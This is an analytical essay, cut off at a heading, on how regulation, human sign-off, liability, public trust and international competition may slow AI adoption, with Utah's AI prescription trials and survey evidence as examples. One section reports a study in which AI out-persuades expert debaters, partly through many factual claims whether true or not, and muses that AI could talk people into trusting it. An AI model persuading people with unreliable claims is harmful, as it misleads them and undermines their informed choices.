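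Utah refused to suspend its trial of AI prescription renewals because doctors were still reviewing every refill, as KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports. In May the state considered whether the AI should have to see patients' existing health records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the advantages of such access with the information that American prescribers routinely have when they renew a medicine. This comparison is fair because the AI should be judged against what doctors actually do. But to judge which is safer, the state would also need to know how often doctors' renewals contain dangerous mistakes.

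Utah has since gone further. In October 2026 Nolla Health began using AI to write new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, the next 400 patients' afterwards, and then at least 10 per cent each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Each prescription still carries a clinician's name, though the AI writes it. This time the company met the licensing board before starting, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

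Utah can waive only its own laws. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes Doctronic responsible for getting any federal permission it needs. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Doctronic's trial therefore depends partly on federal officials continuing not to intervene.

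### Keeping a person in charge

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants, scoring people for credit or deciding who gets public benefits. Companies must design these systems so that a person can oversee them. The overseer must understand the system's limits, watch for relying on it too much, and be able to overrule it or switch it off. The Act does not generally require a person to approve every decision, but for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

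In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the EU's AI Act and the FDA's supervision of devices as examples of safety rules that limit how fast AI spreads. But the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready.

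An older European data protection law still gives people a right, with exceptions, not to have important decisions about them made solely by a machine. In 2023 the EU's highest court applied the law to a German credit-scoring agency and held that the score itself could count as the decision if a lender relied on it heavily. A bank therefore cannot avoid the rule just by having an employee pass on the computer's answer.

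Some American states have become stricter. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, two months after Nevada passed a similar law. A licensed therapist in Illinois can use AI for notes and scheduling, but the AI cannot treat the client. In California, a health insurer can refuse care as medically unnecessary only if a licensed clinician makes the decision, and in 2026 the state banned employers from firing workers on an AI's decision alone. The therapy bans probably restrict what companies can sell more than what people can do, since anyone can still discuss their depression with a general chatbot.

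### What a signature costs

If a doctor must spend three minutes on each AI decision, one doctor can clear at most 20 an hour, however fast the AI is. If each case used to take the doctor 15 minutes, AI can make that doctor at most five times as productive.

This limit matters less where people need few decisions. One doctor could have handled all 2,317 of Utah's requests in under three weeks, at three minutes each. The trial was small because few patients used it, perhaps because they distrusted it or had never heard of it, and not because of the signatures. If each of the roughly one million doctors in the United States spent an hour a day signing, they could clear 20 million decisions a day at the same pace.

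The limit matters much more for services that are possible only with AI. A system that adjusted the medicines of ten million patients every day would need 62,500 doctors signing prescriptions for eight hours a day. Checking only 10 per cent, as planned for Nolla, would reduce that to 6,250. Sampling one prescription in ten can reveal a pattern of errors, but it can't protect each patient because the doctors never see nine tenths of the mistakes.

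Having doctors check all of an AI's prescription renewals would improve safety by catching some of its errors. Suppose the AI is wrong in 3 per cent of renewals and doctors catch two thirds of its mistakes. Reviewing a million renewals at three minutes each would take 50,000 hours and prevent 20,000 errors, or one for every two and a half hours of work. That would be well worth it if many of the errors were dangerous. If the AI were wrong only 0.03 per cent of the time, preventing one error would take 250 hours, and those doctors might do more good by seeing patients.

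The two-thirds figure may also be optimistic. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. The researchers had planted the errors, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary work, but even experts often followed bad advice.

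Doctors can also fail to follow good advice. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues tested 50 doctors on difficult cases. Doctors using GPT-4, an older language model, scored 76 per cent, while those without it scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored about 92 per cent. The cases were written summaries, which are easier for a language model than a frightened patient's vague account. Still, requiring a reviewer's signature could make results worse if the reviewer can overrule an AI that is usually right.

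A 2024 review of 106 experiments, by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. That supports requiring a reviewer's signature for a weak system but counts against requiring one for a general AI, unless the reviewer has information the AI lacks, such as a recent blood test.

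Some reviewers barely look at what they sign. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, using a system that let them sign off in batches. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. A law that requires a signature, but not enough time to read, may therefore add little delay and little safety.

AI can reduce the work of human review by directing it to the riskiest cases. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, an AI sorted mammograms by risk. Two radiologists would normally read every mammogram, but in the AI group one read most of them and two read only the riskiest. Radiologists detected 29 per cent more cancers in that group, with 44 per cent less reading work. A person still read every scan, so the hospitals saved this labour without removing human sign-off.

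### Who pays when the AI is wrong

When a doctor renews a prescription by mistake, the patient knows who is responsible, and the doctor normally has malpractice insurance. With Doctronic, responsibility could fall on the developer, a doctor who reviewed earlier cases, the state, the pharmacy or the patient who accepted the terms. Nonalgorithmic reports that those terms deny any doctor-patient relationship, cap damages and send disputes to individual arbitration. The state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but the terms may make them hard to use. Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not settled who is liable, mostly because nobody has brought them a case.

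Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for its AI, so at least one insurer is willing to cover a medical AI. But insurers have little evidence for setting the price. If each serious injury costs $1 million and the company charges $4 per prescription renewal, four injuries per million renewals would use up all of its revenue from them. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 750,000 renewals without an injury. Fewer than 600 would be too few to rule out a rate of one injury in 200. Insurers can also use other evidence, such as tests on old cases, but a cautious insurer might still charge a high premium or refuse coverage. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI from general business policies.

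Liability could also speed up adoption once an AI is clearly good. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked people to imagine themselves as jurors judging a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. 56 per cent sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with 73 per cent when an AI had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. A hospital might therefore buy the AI to avoid being sued for not using it. Its doctors might also stop overruling the AI to avoid being sued, which would make their signatures less useful as a safety check.

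### Releasing the model itself

All of these requirements apply to particular uses of AI, and far fewer apply to the underlying model. As of December 2026, neither the EU nor the United States generally requires a company to get government approval before releasing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models.

The EU comes closer than the United States to requiring permission. Developers of the largest models must notify the European Commission, assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, order changes and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or take it off the market. But the Commission does not have to approve a model first, so a company can release one before officials have finished examining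 it.

American rules mostly require disclosure. California has required large developers to publish their safety plans since January 2026, and New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Illinois also has a law on frontier models, but none of the three states licenses individual models. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in 2026 is voluntary and creates no legal duty to wait.

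China comes closest to requiring a permit. A company must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, and in practice it waits for regulators to accept the filing. The official testing standard calls for at least 2,000 questions to check the model's answers and at least 500 more that it should refuse. The questions mostly test for political and other forbidden content. The rules cover only services for the Chinese public, so a laboratory can develop a model and use it internally without filing.

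A general AI could reach the American public before any regulator had examined it. On the day it was released, a patient could ask it about her chest pain and perhaps get better advice than her doctor would give. She would still need a licensed clinician to order a scan or prescribe a drug.

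## Do people refuse advice from an AI?

The patient doesn't need anyone's permission to ask a general AI about her chest pain, but she may not believe the answer. Barnett expected people to want a long track record before trusting AI with safety-critical work, and many surveys find that most people distrust AI. But people can express distrust in what they say, what they do or how they vote, and each could cause a different kind of delay.

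Stated trust is how much people tell survey researchers they trust AI. If people who say they distrust AI never try it, demand will be low and AI will spread slowly. Reliance is how far people act on an AI's advice. A patient who consults an AI and then ignores it counts as a user but gets no benefit. People may also want the government to restrict AI, and they can press for this by voting, protesting or objecting to a particular project.

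Restricting AI can cause the most delay because it also affects people who trust it. Patients who refuse to see an AI doctor don't stop others from seeing one, but if 60 per cent of voters got AI doctors banned, everyone would have to wait.

### What people say

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. Only 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, according to The New Times, although 66 per cent used AI regularly and 83 per cent expected it to bring a wide range of benefits. In 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed before ChatGPT appeared, people now used AI more but trusted it less and worried about it more.

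Survey results on trust in AI depend heavily on the question. YouGov (2026) found in February that 58 per cent of Americans trusted AI not much or not at all. A month later, Quinnipiac University asked how often people could trust information generated by AI. AI Directory (2026) reports that 21 per cent said most or almost all of the time, 49 per cent said some of the time, and 27 per cent said hardly ever. "Some of the time" is a sensible answer about a tool that is sometimes wrong, and people who give it may still follow advice they have checked.

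Other survey questions measure trust in companies rather than in AI's accuracy. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) also found that less than half of American adults trusted information from government agencies, so low trust in AI doesn't mean that people would rather listen to an official.

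The results of international surveys about AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* asked people in 25 countries whether AI in daily life made them more concerned, more excited or equally both. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned and 16 per cent more excited. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reported the two feelings separately in 30 countries and found that 52 per cent of people were excited and 53 per cent nervous, which suggests that many feel both.

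In December 2022, Pew found that 60 per cent of Americans would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a quarter of Americans were using chatbots to diagnose symptoms. The two questions differ, since a patient can ignore a chatbot more easily than a doctor who relies on AI. But the results still suggest that discomfort with an imagined use is a poor guide to what people will do when the tool is free and on their phone.

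Opinions about AI in government depend on the task. In another Pew survey, from June 2025, about 70 per cent of Americans wanted AI to play at least some role in detecting fraud in benefit claims. Far fewer wanted it to help decide how to govern the country.

### What people do

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, roughly one in seven people in the world. In January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week were asking it about health and wellness. Many of these questions are probably about minor matters such as diet or a sore knee, but with this many people asking, it is hard to argue that the public refuses to consult an AI.

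Kikuchi and her co-authors surveyed 3,488 American adults and found that 34 per cent used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, such as understanding lab results. About half of these users called the information extremely or very helpful, and nearly all the rest called it somewhat helpful. Pew Research Center's *Where do Americans get health information, and what do they trust?* (2026) found that people who used chatbots for health were more likely to call them convenient than accurate. They seem to use chatbots as people use search engines, without fully trusting them.

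Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* reports that in October 2025, 85 per cent of Americans still got health information from doctors and other providers at least sometimes, compared with 22 per cent who got it from chatbots.

Attitudes to AI do matter: 60 per cent of Americans who were more excited than concerned about it used chatbots for health, compared with 21 per cent of those who were more concerned. But people who never use chatbots cite lack of interest more often than distrust. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked them for their reasons in *Americans and AI 2026*, and six in ten said a lack of interest was a major one, more than cited worries about privacy or accuracy. About seven in ten didn't expect to start within a year. Three quarters of Americans over 65, the group that needs the most medical care, were non-users.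 Older people's lack of interest could therefore delay some benefits of medical AI even if nobody objected to it.

### Measuring reliance

A large number of users doesn't show that people follow the advice. To measure that, psychologists ask someone for an estimate, show them advice, and let them revise their answer. The weight they put on the advice is

(final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate)

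If someone guesses 100, is advised that the answer is 160 and settles on 130, they have moved 30 of the 60 points towards the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

The best weight to put on advice depends on how good the advice is. Suppose an AI's typical error is a third the size of a person's, and their errors are unrelated. The person should put a weight of 0.9 on the AI's advice. If she used only half that weight, her typical error would fall by about 43 per cent, compared with 67 per cent if she copied the AI. So a sceptic who moves less than halfway towards the AI's answer still gets nearly two thirds of the benefit of copying it.

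### The founding experiments

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published the experiments that made "algorithm aversion" a standard term. In one, about 360 people were asked to predict how well MBA students would do, using details from their applications. They could earn money for accuracy, and chose whether to rely on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. About two thirds of those who had seen no earlier forecasts chose the model. Among those who had watched the model make forecasts, including some bad ones, only about a quarter did, even though the model was more accurate than the participants.

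Jennifer Logg and colleagues seemed to find the opposite in 2019. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice. People who were told the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way toward it on average, compared with 30% for those told it came from other people. Logg called this "algorithm appreciation", and found it again when people predicted which songs would be popular and who would be attracted to whom.

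The two results conflict less than their names suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and most of Dietvorst's participants were also happy to use the model until they saw it err. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* attributes the change to people's expectation that a machine will be perfect. They therefore take one error as a sign that it doesn't work, but blame a person's error on the circumstances. In later experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

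In 2019, Chiara Longoni and colleagues offered 228 students a free stress test. They described the test as equally accurate whether a doctor or a computer made the diagnosis, but 40 per cent signed up when a doctor would make it and only 27 per cent when a computer would. Further experiments suggested that people resisted medical AI because they thought it would overlook what was unusual about them. The resistance disappeared when the AI supported a doctor who made the final decision.

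All these experiments used simple algorithms or descriptions of imaginary ones. None let people question the machine, as they can with a chatbot. Patients might not think a general AI was overlooking anything if it asked them detailed questions about their lives.

### What the later evidence adds

Two large reviews from 2025 combine hundreds of such results. They measure effects in standard deviations (d), and a negative number means that people preferred humans. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) covered 76,142 participants over two decades and found an average effect of −0.21. At that size, if one random person rated a human and another rated an AI, the human would get the better rating about 56 per cent of the time. The aversion was smaller in more realistic experiments and close to zero in the most recent years. It was stronger for transport and public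 safety than for business uses.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) analysed 163 studies with 82,078 participants to find out when people prefer an AI to a human. Participants preferred the AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment (d = 0.27). When either condition was missing, they preferred the human (d = −0.50). According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer the AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales or working out a painting's age.

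Greater capability would therefore remove only one of the two obstacles. In *Me vs. the machine?*, 283 people rated their preference for advice from an AI or a human on ten topics, using a scale from 0 (AI) to 100 (human). The average rating was 63, and participants preferred the AI only for technology and software. They preferred humans most strongly for dating and relationships. People may still want human advice on such subjects however good AI becomes, but this would hardly slow down the economy.

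People who are wary of AI may be careful rather than hostile. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* describes two experiments in which participants took longer to judge medical advice when it came from an AI. In one of them, they also agreed with the AI less often on difficult cases. The researchers concluded that people wanted stronger evidence before accepting or rejecting the advice. Such caution adds seconds or minutes to each decision.

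Most of this research is about advice, but a general AI could also act by itself. *From Tools to Agents*, a review covering more than 119,000 people, distinguishes accepting AI as a tool from accepting it as an agent. For example, someone may welcome an AI's advice about their pension but not want it to move the money.

### Following bad advice

People can also trust AI too much. In 2025 Shruthi Shekar and colleagues showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some from doctors and some from an AI. Participants could not reliably tell them apart. They rated even the AI's inaccurate answers about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they would be about as likely to follow the advice. Participants only reported what they would do, and nobody's health was at stake, but their responses were the opposite of the refusal that the argument for delay predicts.

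Gillespie and her team found something similar at work, where 66 per cent of the people who used AI said they relied on its output without checking its accuracy. More than half said they had made mistakes because of AI.

People can also fail to benefit from good advice without refusing it. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and what they should do. The language models could identify a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases when given the full description. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used a search engine or another method they would normally choose. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The models dated from 2024, and a general AI should be much better at asking for the details it needs,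 so it seems better technology could shorten this delay.

Over-reliance speeds up adoption at first but could slow it later. If people follow bad advice and some of them die, the news may make the public less willing to use AI, just as Dietvorst's participants became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make errors. Politicians can also respond to the deaths with rules that cover everyone.

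### Does distrust fall with use?

Aversion in experiments has faded as AI has become familiar, but Americans' general opinion of AI has not improved with use.

| American adults | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI chatbots (Pew) | 33% in 2024 | 51% |
| Think AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | 39% |
| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | 27% |
| Have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI (Pew) | 62% in 2024 | 67% |

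The figures probably understate the growth in chatbot use, because Pew Research Center (2026) asked in 2024 whether people had ever used a chatbot and in 2026 whether they ever use one. The later question excludes anyone who tried one and stopped.

Young adults are the clearest exception to the idea that familiarity brings trust. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT. Yet 47 per cent of adults under 30 told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, up from 36 per cent a year earlier. Gottfried and colleagues also found that people under 30 were more pessimistic than older adults about AI's effects on society and on themselves.

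One explanation is that people who use AI learn what it can do but don't become less worried about its consequences. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who thought AI gave worse medical advice than people fell by five percentage points between 2023 and 2026. The share who thought it did more harm than good was 40 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2026, after dipping in between. By 2026, 79 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. About seven in ten told Pew that AI would make their personal information less secure.

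Private reliance on a general AI and political opposition to it could grow at the same time, so being useful may not be enough to win people over. Better advice should make individuals more willing to follow it, but a system that can do most mental work is also a greater threat to jobs.

### Doctors and officials

Professionals seem harder to convince than the public. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites earlier research finding that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts in a field. In one of Logg's experiments, national security professionals gave advice less weight than ordinary people did, whether it came from an algorithm or a human, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Their resistance partly reflects confidence in their own judgement rather than a special dislike of machines.

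But the evidence is mixed. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment often followed an AI when it was wrong. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, 66 per cent of doctors said they used AI in their work, up from 38 per cent a year earlier, though much of that use was for paperwork. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found no evidence that people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert.

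Experts' doubts matter more than other people's because experts decide for others. A doctor who ignores an AI affects the treatment of hundreds of patients. Doctors' doubts can also lengthen waiting lists. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) points out that how far clinicians rely on an algorithm changes how quickly they see patients. Suppose a clinic, like the permit office described earlier, can handle ten cases a week and receives nine. If doctors' extra checking cut its capacity by 5 per cent, the average wait would double from one week to two.

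Professional bodies can also ask for restrictions. Utah's medical licensing board did so over AI prescriptions, but the state refused. Doctors have relevant knowledge about the risks and a financial interest in keeping the work, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributes to their opposition.

### Can AI talk people round?

The argument for delay assumes that people would come to trust a general AI slowly. The AI might speed this up by persuading them to trust it, and current systems are already persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI changed voters' minds mainly by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

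*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person, and rated it again. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent hours preparing. The gap was still 4.1 points after the debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said in their place.

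The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It wrote almost 300 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

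The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation would therefore do little to build lasting trust. Regular conversations might do more, and hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, but the researchers didn't test that. They also didn't try to change what people think about AI itself. Opponents of AI can use the same tools, and the public may want more restrictions if it learns how easily AI can mislead people.

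### When opposition becomes a rule

General worry about AI doesn't automatically lead to laws. About two thirds of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too fast, yet the United States does not require approval for frontier models. Opposition seems to work faster when a particular decision harms people who can identify who made it.

England's exam results in 2020 are a well-documented example, although the algorithm was a fairly simple statistical formula and not AI in today's sense. The government had cancelled A-levels, the exams that largely decide university places, because of Covid, so teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, expected teachers to be generous and used the formula to adjust the grades to fit each school's past results. On 13 August, pupils learnt that the formula had lowered almost 40 per cent of the grades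 teachers had estimated. A strong pupil at a school with a weak record could lose a university place because earlier pupils there had done badly.

Teenagers protested outside the education ministry, and some of the government's own MPs complained. On 17 August, four days after the results came out, the government abandoned the formula and gave pupils the grade their teachers had chosen, unless the formula had given them a higher one. The share of A and A* grades rose to 38 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent in 2019, so Ofqual had been right that teachers would grade generously. When Covid stopped exams again the following year, the government used teachers' grades without an algorithm.

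The pupils' complaint was much like that of Longoni's students, who feared that a machine would treat them as average. But unlike the students, who could decline a stress test they distrusted, the pupils could not decline their grades. That helps explain why people can welcome private advice from an AI and still fight a public decision made by one. This kind of delay is therefore more likely for uses that governments impose on people, such as deciding benefits or policing streets, than for services people choose.

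Elected politicians also respond to broader opinion. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found that most Americans favoured government regulation and independent testing of AI. About 80 per cent wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly.

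People can want rules for AI without wanting to stop it. In a 2025 British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent about two years earlier. Among these people, an approval process might delay a product's launch but speed up its spread afterwards.

Restrictions can also be temporary. New Orleans banned its police from using facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, after violent crime had risen, the city council allowed it again for investigating serious offences. Voters and politicians became more willing to accept the technology once they saw a pressing use for it. A general AI with an effective treatment for dementia would create much stronger pressure to lift restrictions than the rise in crime did.

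Stanford HAI (2026) found that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their governments to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. A use of AI that voters block in Britain or the United States might therefore face much less opposition in Singapore or Indonesia.

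## Could one permissive country move fast on its own?

Some people think most bans on AI would be short-lived, because a ban in Britain, for example, would not bind Singapore. One participant in the 2021 discussion of Barnett's post argued that governments would have no real choice but to allow AI. If a country let AI drive its lorries and taxis, its companies would no longer have to pay several million drivers and could undercut companies in countries that forbade it. Those countries would become uncompetitive, and firms that held back would go broke.

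As an example, the participant imagined that China banned advanced AI and Australia allowed it. Australia could use AI to work mines too dangerous for people and to build factories that build more factories. Within five to ten years, Australia, with 25 million people and perhaps a few million foreign specialists, would have a larger industrial output than China. China would then have to lift its ban or stop being a superpower.

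Barnett has since moved towards this view. In 2021 he expected regulation to hold AI back as it had held back nuclear power. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that any nation that refuses advanced AI will quickly fall far behind the rest of the world. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from running into a valley. They wrote the essay for their company, Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

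### How long would catching up take?

Suppose a country starts with a share s of world output and grows at a rate g, while the rest of the world grows at a rate r. The number of years until its output equals everyone else's combined is

ln((1 − s)/s) / ln((1 + g)/(1 + r))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The top line measures the gap, and the bottom line measures how much of it the country closes each year. The table assumes that the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent a year.

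| Starting share of world output | 10% growth a year | 30% growth a year | 100% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 70 years | 20 years | 7 years |
| 5 per cent | 45 years | 13 years | 4 years |
| 25 per cent | 17 years | 5 years | Under 2 years |

Australia produces between 1 and 2 per cent of world output, and the United States about 25 per cent.

Australia would find it easier to overtake China than to match the whole world. China's economy is roughly ten times the size of Australia's. If China grew by 5 per cent a year, Australia would need to grow by about 32 per cent a year to catch up in ten years, or about 66 per cent a year to catch up in five. Australia's industry would probably have to grow faster still, because the country manufactures little.

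These figures assume that fast growth starts at once and continues for years, and that the country never runs short of energy, minerals or buyers. China grew by about 10 per cent a year for three decades, and no large economy has sustained close to 30 per cent. The bottleneck formula also applies inside the permissive country. If the country let AI write software but kept it out of mines and building sites, the tasks left to people would limit its growth.

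Catching up also depends on other countries keeping their bans for the whole period. A country that began with 1 per cent of world output and grew by 30 per cent a year, while the rest grew by 3 per cent, would have only about 3 per cent after five years and about 9 per cent after ten. Its share would stop rising once the others lifted their bans and grew just as fast. But pressure on other governments could build long before the country caught up. In five years its output would nearly quadruple while output elsewhere rose by 16 per cent, and voters elsewhere would notice the difference in living standards.

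A small country's prospects look worse once others have the same AI. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens if general AI lets countries turn output into more workers, who produce more output. Growth then speeds up as an economy gets larger, so large economies pull away from small ones. Even the United States, with a quarter of world output, could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded with one another. It would need to start with more than half of world output. In this model, Australia's advantage lasts only as long as China's ban, after which China benefits from having the larger economy.

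Forethought thinks the leader's biggest problem would be copying. Foreign companies can take a new robot apart, and they can train their own models on the answers of a model they pay to use. In an online debate about *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a critic argued that if the leader's economy were developing 100 times as fast as usual, a product would be obsolete before human engineers abroad had worked out how to imitate it. The essay's defender expected other countries to have capable AI too, and to use it for the copying. A country could still do that if it banned only AI doctors, but not if it kept AI out of its engineering offices.

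### Nuclear weapons and smuggled machines

Erdil and Besiroglu made a more careful version of the argument in 2023. They accept that governments could slow AI, for example by restricting the largest training runs, barring AI from hospitals and courtrooms unless people supervise it, or using copyright law to limit training data. But to prevent explosive growth, the restrictions would have to hold across much of the world for decades, which they judge "unlikely".

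One of their reasons is that restrictions on building AI would get harder to enforce, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. Estimates for image recognition suggest that the amount needed halves every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, a system that needs a vast data centre today would need a thousandth of the computing power in roughly 8 to 13 years. Inspectors who can find a vast data centre would struggle to find a few ordinary servers. This reason applies less to restrictions on use, because a hospital that employs an unlicensed AI surgeon is easy to find however little computing the surgeon needs.

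Their other reason is that AI could bring both enormous wealth and a decisive military advantage, so they expect its regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear energy. Governments cooperate on arms control, but not well enough to have stopped nuclear weapons from spreading. Still, the comparison leaves some room for restraint, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons more than 80 years after the first test, and many others could have built them. Military rivalry may also do little to speed up civilian uses, because a government can give AI to its army and still ban AI doctors. It would feel pressure to allow AI in the rest of its economy mainly if its rivals' faster growth let them build far more weapons.

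Erdil and Besiroglu cite the example of England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery during the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, workers left anyway, and people smuggled out machines and blueprints. By the 1840s the policy looked futile, and Parliament repealed it. Barnett and colleagues use the same example.

England tried to keep its machines in the country, but manufacturers in France and the United States were eager to have them. This history is good evidence that a leading country can't keep a valuable technology to itself. It is much weaker evidence that a government can't refuse one, because a country that bans AI doctors controls its own hospitals far better than England controlled foreign factories. If anything, the English case counts against the idea that a permissive country could get far ahead, because its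 inventions would leak to countries willing to use them.

### What the country would need

Giving permission costs a government very little, but a country that wanted to grow by 30 per cent a year would also need:

- capable AI models and the chips to run them
- electricity and capital
- customers, most of them abroad for a small country
- permission that investors expect to last
- the ability to resist pressure from larger states

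Erdil and Besiroglu's figures give a rough idea of the capital a country would need. They estimated in 2023 that the computing and electricity for one digital worker would cost about $15,000 if AI software became as efficient as the human brain. Ten million such workers, a large addition to Australia's workforce, would cost $150 billion. But nobody knows how much computation the brain does, and on a higher estimate that they also consider, the cost would be $1.5 trillion, not far below Australia's annual output. Physical work also needs robots. At the price they cite for an industrial robot, around $100,000, a million would cost another $100 billion.

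Those sums are large but not absurd. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, an economy could grow by more than 30 per cent a year if it invested about 20 per cent of its output, as many rich countries already do. If its machines wore out quickly, it would need to invest about 40 per cent. Foreign investors could supply some of the money.

Electricity may take longer to arrange than capital. On the same figures, ten million digital workers would need roughly six million of the most advanced chips of 2023. At about a kilowatt for each chip and its cooling, they would use six gigawatts, the output of about six large nuclear reactors. Besides being permissive about AI, the country would therefore need to approve power stations and transmission lines quickly, and Australia's imagined mines and factories would need planning permission too.

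No country makes everything it would need. Advanced chips, for instance, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and factories run by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The United States could perhaps recover from that, but a small country that imports all its advanced chips would stop growing once it could not buy more.

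Investors also need to believe that the permission will last. A mine or factory may take ten years to repay its cost, and a new government can withdraw permission in a day before then. Texas welcomed data centres and then froze them under the same governor. A country with stable politics, or a treaty that protects investors, would have an advantage over one that had only passed the loosest law.

The critic in the online debate thought that even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and if nobody attacked it or imposed a strong trade embargo. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because larger states would have plenty of time to act. After five years of 30 per cent annual growth, a country that began with 1 per cent of world output would produce only about 3 per cent, so the others would lose little by cutting it off. If it doubled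 its output every year, it would have more than a fifth of world output after five years, and the others would have much less time to act.

### Rules on making and rules on use

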